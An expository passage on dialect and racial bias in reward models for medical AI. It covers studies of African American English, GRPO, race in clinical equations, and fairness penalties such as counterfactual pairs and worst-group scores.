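Most people don't tell a chatbot their race, but their wording may suggest it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in the dialect. On average, the reward models picked the better answer 78% of the time in mainstream English and 74% in African American English. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

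A reward model scored answers to the prompt "Can you help me interpret my blood test results?", with the same answers written in either mainstream English or African American English. In mainstream English, an answer that advised seeing a professional scored higher than one that eagerly offered to review the results. In African American English, the order was reversed. People could disagree about which answer is better, but the dialect shouldn't change which one scores higher.

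The reward models also gave lower scores to the rewritten answers, though this may partly reflect clumsy rewriting. On human-written texts, nine of the 17 models favoured African American English and six favoured mainstream English. The models preferred replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American English. Some speakers may want that too, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect.

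GRPO compares answers to the same message, so it removes any dialect bias that lowers all their scores by the same amount. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured this kind of bias by changing the dialect of a question while keeping the answer the same. Scores from eight of ten reward models differed significantly by dialect, but the differences were small and changed direction between subjects. GRPO does not remove errors about which answer is better, so the fall in accuracy that Mire's team found matters more for training.

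A grader may also misread the patient. Yang found that language models lost 3.09 percentage points of accuracy on reasoning questions in African American English, compared with at most 1.23 when the questions contained random typing errors or were in another language. These weren't medical questions, so the loss on patients' messages could be larger or smaller.

### Should the reward ignore race?

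If race were left out of the reward, no answer would gain or lose points for a conclusion based on it, which would have kept out the kidney factor. The strongest objection is that a model that never considered ancestry would miss cases where it changes good care. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with a gene variant called HLA-B*15:02. The variant is most common in parts of Asia, and the drug's American label recommends a genetic test for patients whose ancestry makes the variant likely. American diabetes guidance also recommends considering screening at a body mass index of 23 for Asian Americans with another risk factor, compared with 25 for other adults.

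A third position is to replace race with the factors it stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) argues that removing race from an equation leaves the causes of group differences unexplained. Its lung function equations used sitting height and waist circumference instead of race, and they predicted better than the recommended race-neutral equation in two large datasets. Kidney researchers have developed equations that leave out race and add cystatin C, a second substance in the blood.

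With carbamazepine and diabetes, ancestry is a reason to run a test, which then gives the patient's own result. The kidney factor, by contrast, changed the result itself according to race, with no further measurement to correct it. A reward could therefore give points for recommending a test that ancestry makes worthwhile, and subtract points for adjusting a patient's result by race unless current evidence supports it. Asking about ancestry is also more precise than relying on a broad racial label such as "Asian", since HLA-B*15:02 is common in Thailand but rare in Japan.

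Equal treatment can mean giving different people different answers. Pfohl's team showed raters pairs of questions that differed only in the person's identity or other context, such as location. Equity specialists were more likely than physicians to think the ideal answers should differ.

### Fairness terms and what they can miss

An explicit penalty is the simplest way to build these judgements into a reward. Even a grader that learned the old equation can apply an item as concrete as "Uses a kidney equation with a race factor: −8". But a list of such penalties covers only the falsehoods its author knows about, and a broad penalty for mentioning race could teach a model to leave out the warning about carbamazepine.

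Counterfactual pairs can expose biases that nobody has listed. The developer writes two messages that differ only in the patient's group, or only in dialect, and decides whether the right advice is the same for both. If it is, the reward can penalise any gap between the scores:

reward for the pair = average score − λ × gap

The setting λ controls how much the gap lowers the reward. Suppose the answers to the two versions score 0.9 and 0.6. The average is 0.75 and the gap is 0.3, so at λ = 1 the reward is 0.45. Two mediocre answers that both score 0.5 would get a reward of 0.5, so the model would do better by treating both patients equally badly. Rewarding the lower of the two scores avoids this, because the first pair would get 0.6 and the second 0.5. In GRPO, the program must also calculate the gap separately for each answer, since a penalty shared by the whole group cancels out.

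Patients can get unequal advice even when the answers score equally, because two answers may earn the same points for different things. The developer should also compare the decisions, such as whether the model recommends a scan for each patient.

A worst-group score applies the same idea to the whole model. In this invented example, 90% of messages are in mainstream English and 10% in African American English.

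| | Mainstream English | African American English | Average reward | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.60 |
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.639 | 0.63 |

Model A has the highest average, although its advice to one patient in ten has become much worse. A developer who looked only at the average would release it. Model B has the highest worst-group score. It improves the advice for both groups, and its average is 0.036 lower than model A's.

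This score is easy to use for choosing between finished models but harder to use in training. As with the cost ratio, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any extra weight on the worse-off group's rewards. The developer instead has to show the model that group's messages more often or add the weight after calculating the advantages. More training on those messages won't help if the grader misjudges the dialect, so the developer needs to run the same test on the grader first.

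Small groups also produce unreliable scores. Suppose a model serves 20 groups equally well, the developer tests 50 messages from each, and individual scores typically vary by 0.2. The lowest group will score about 0.05 below the average by chance alone. Merging groups reduces the noise but can hide the people who fare worst. In the OpenEvidence test, the 47% rate for Black transgender women would have been hard to predict from the rates for transgender patients. Developers can avoid this trade-off by writing more test messages for small groups instead of waiting for enough real ones.
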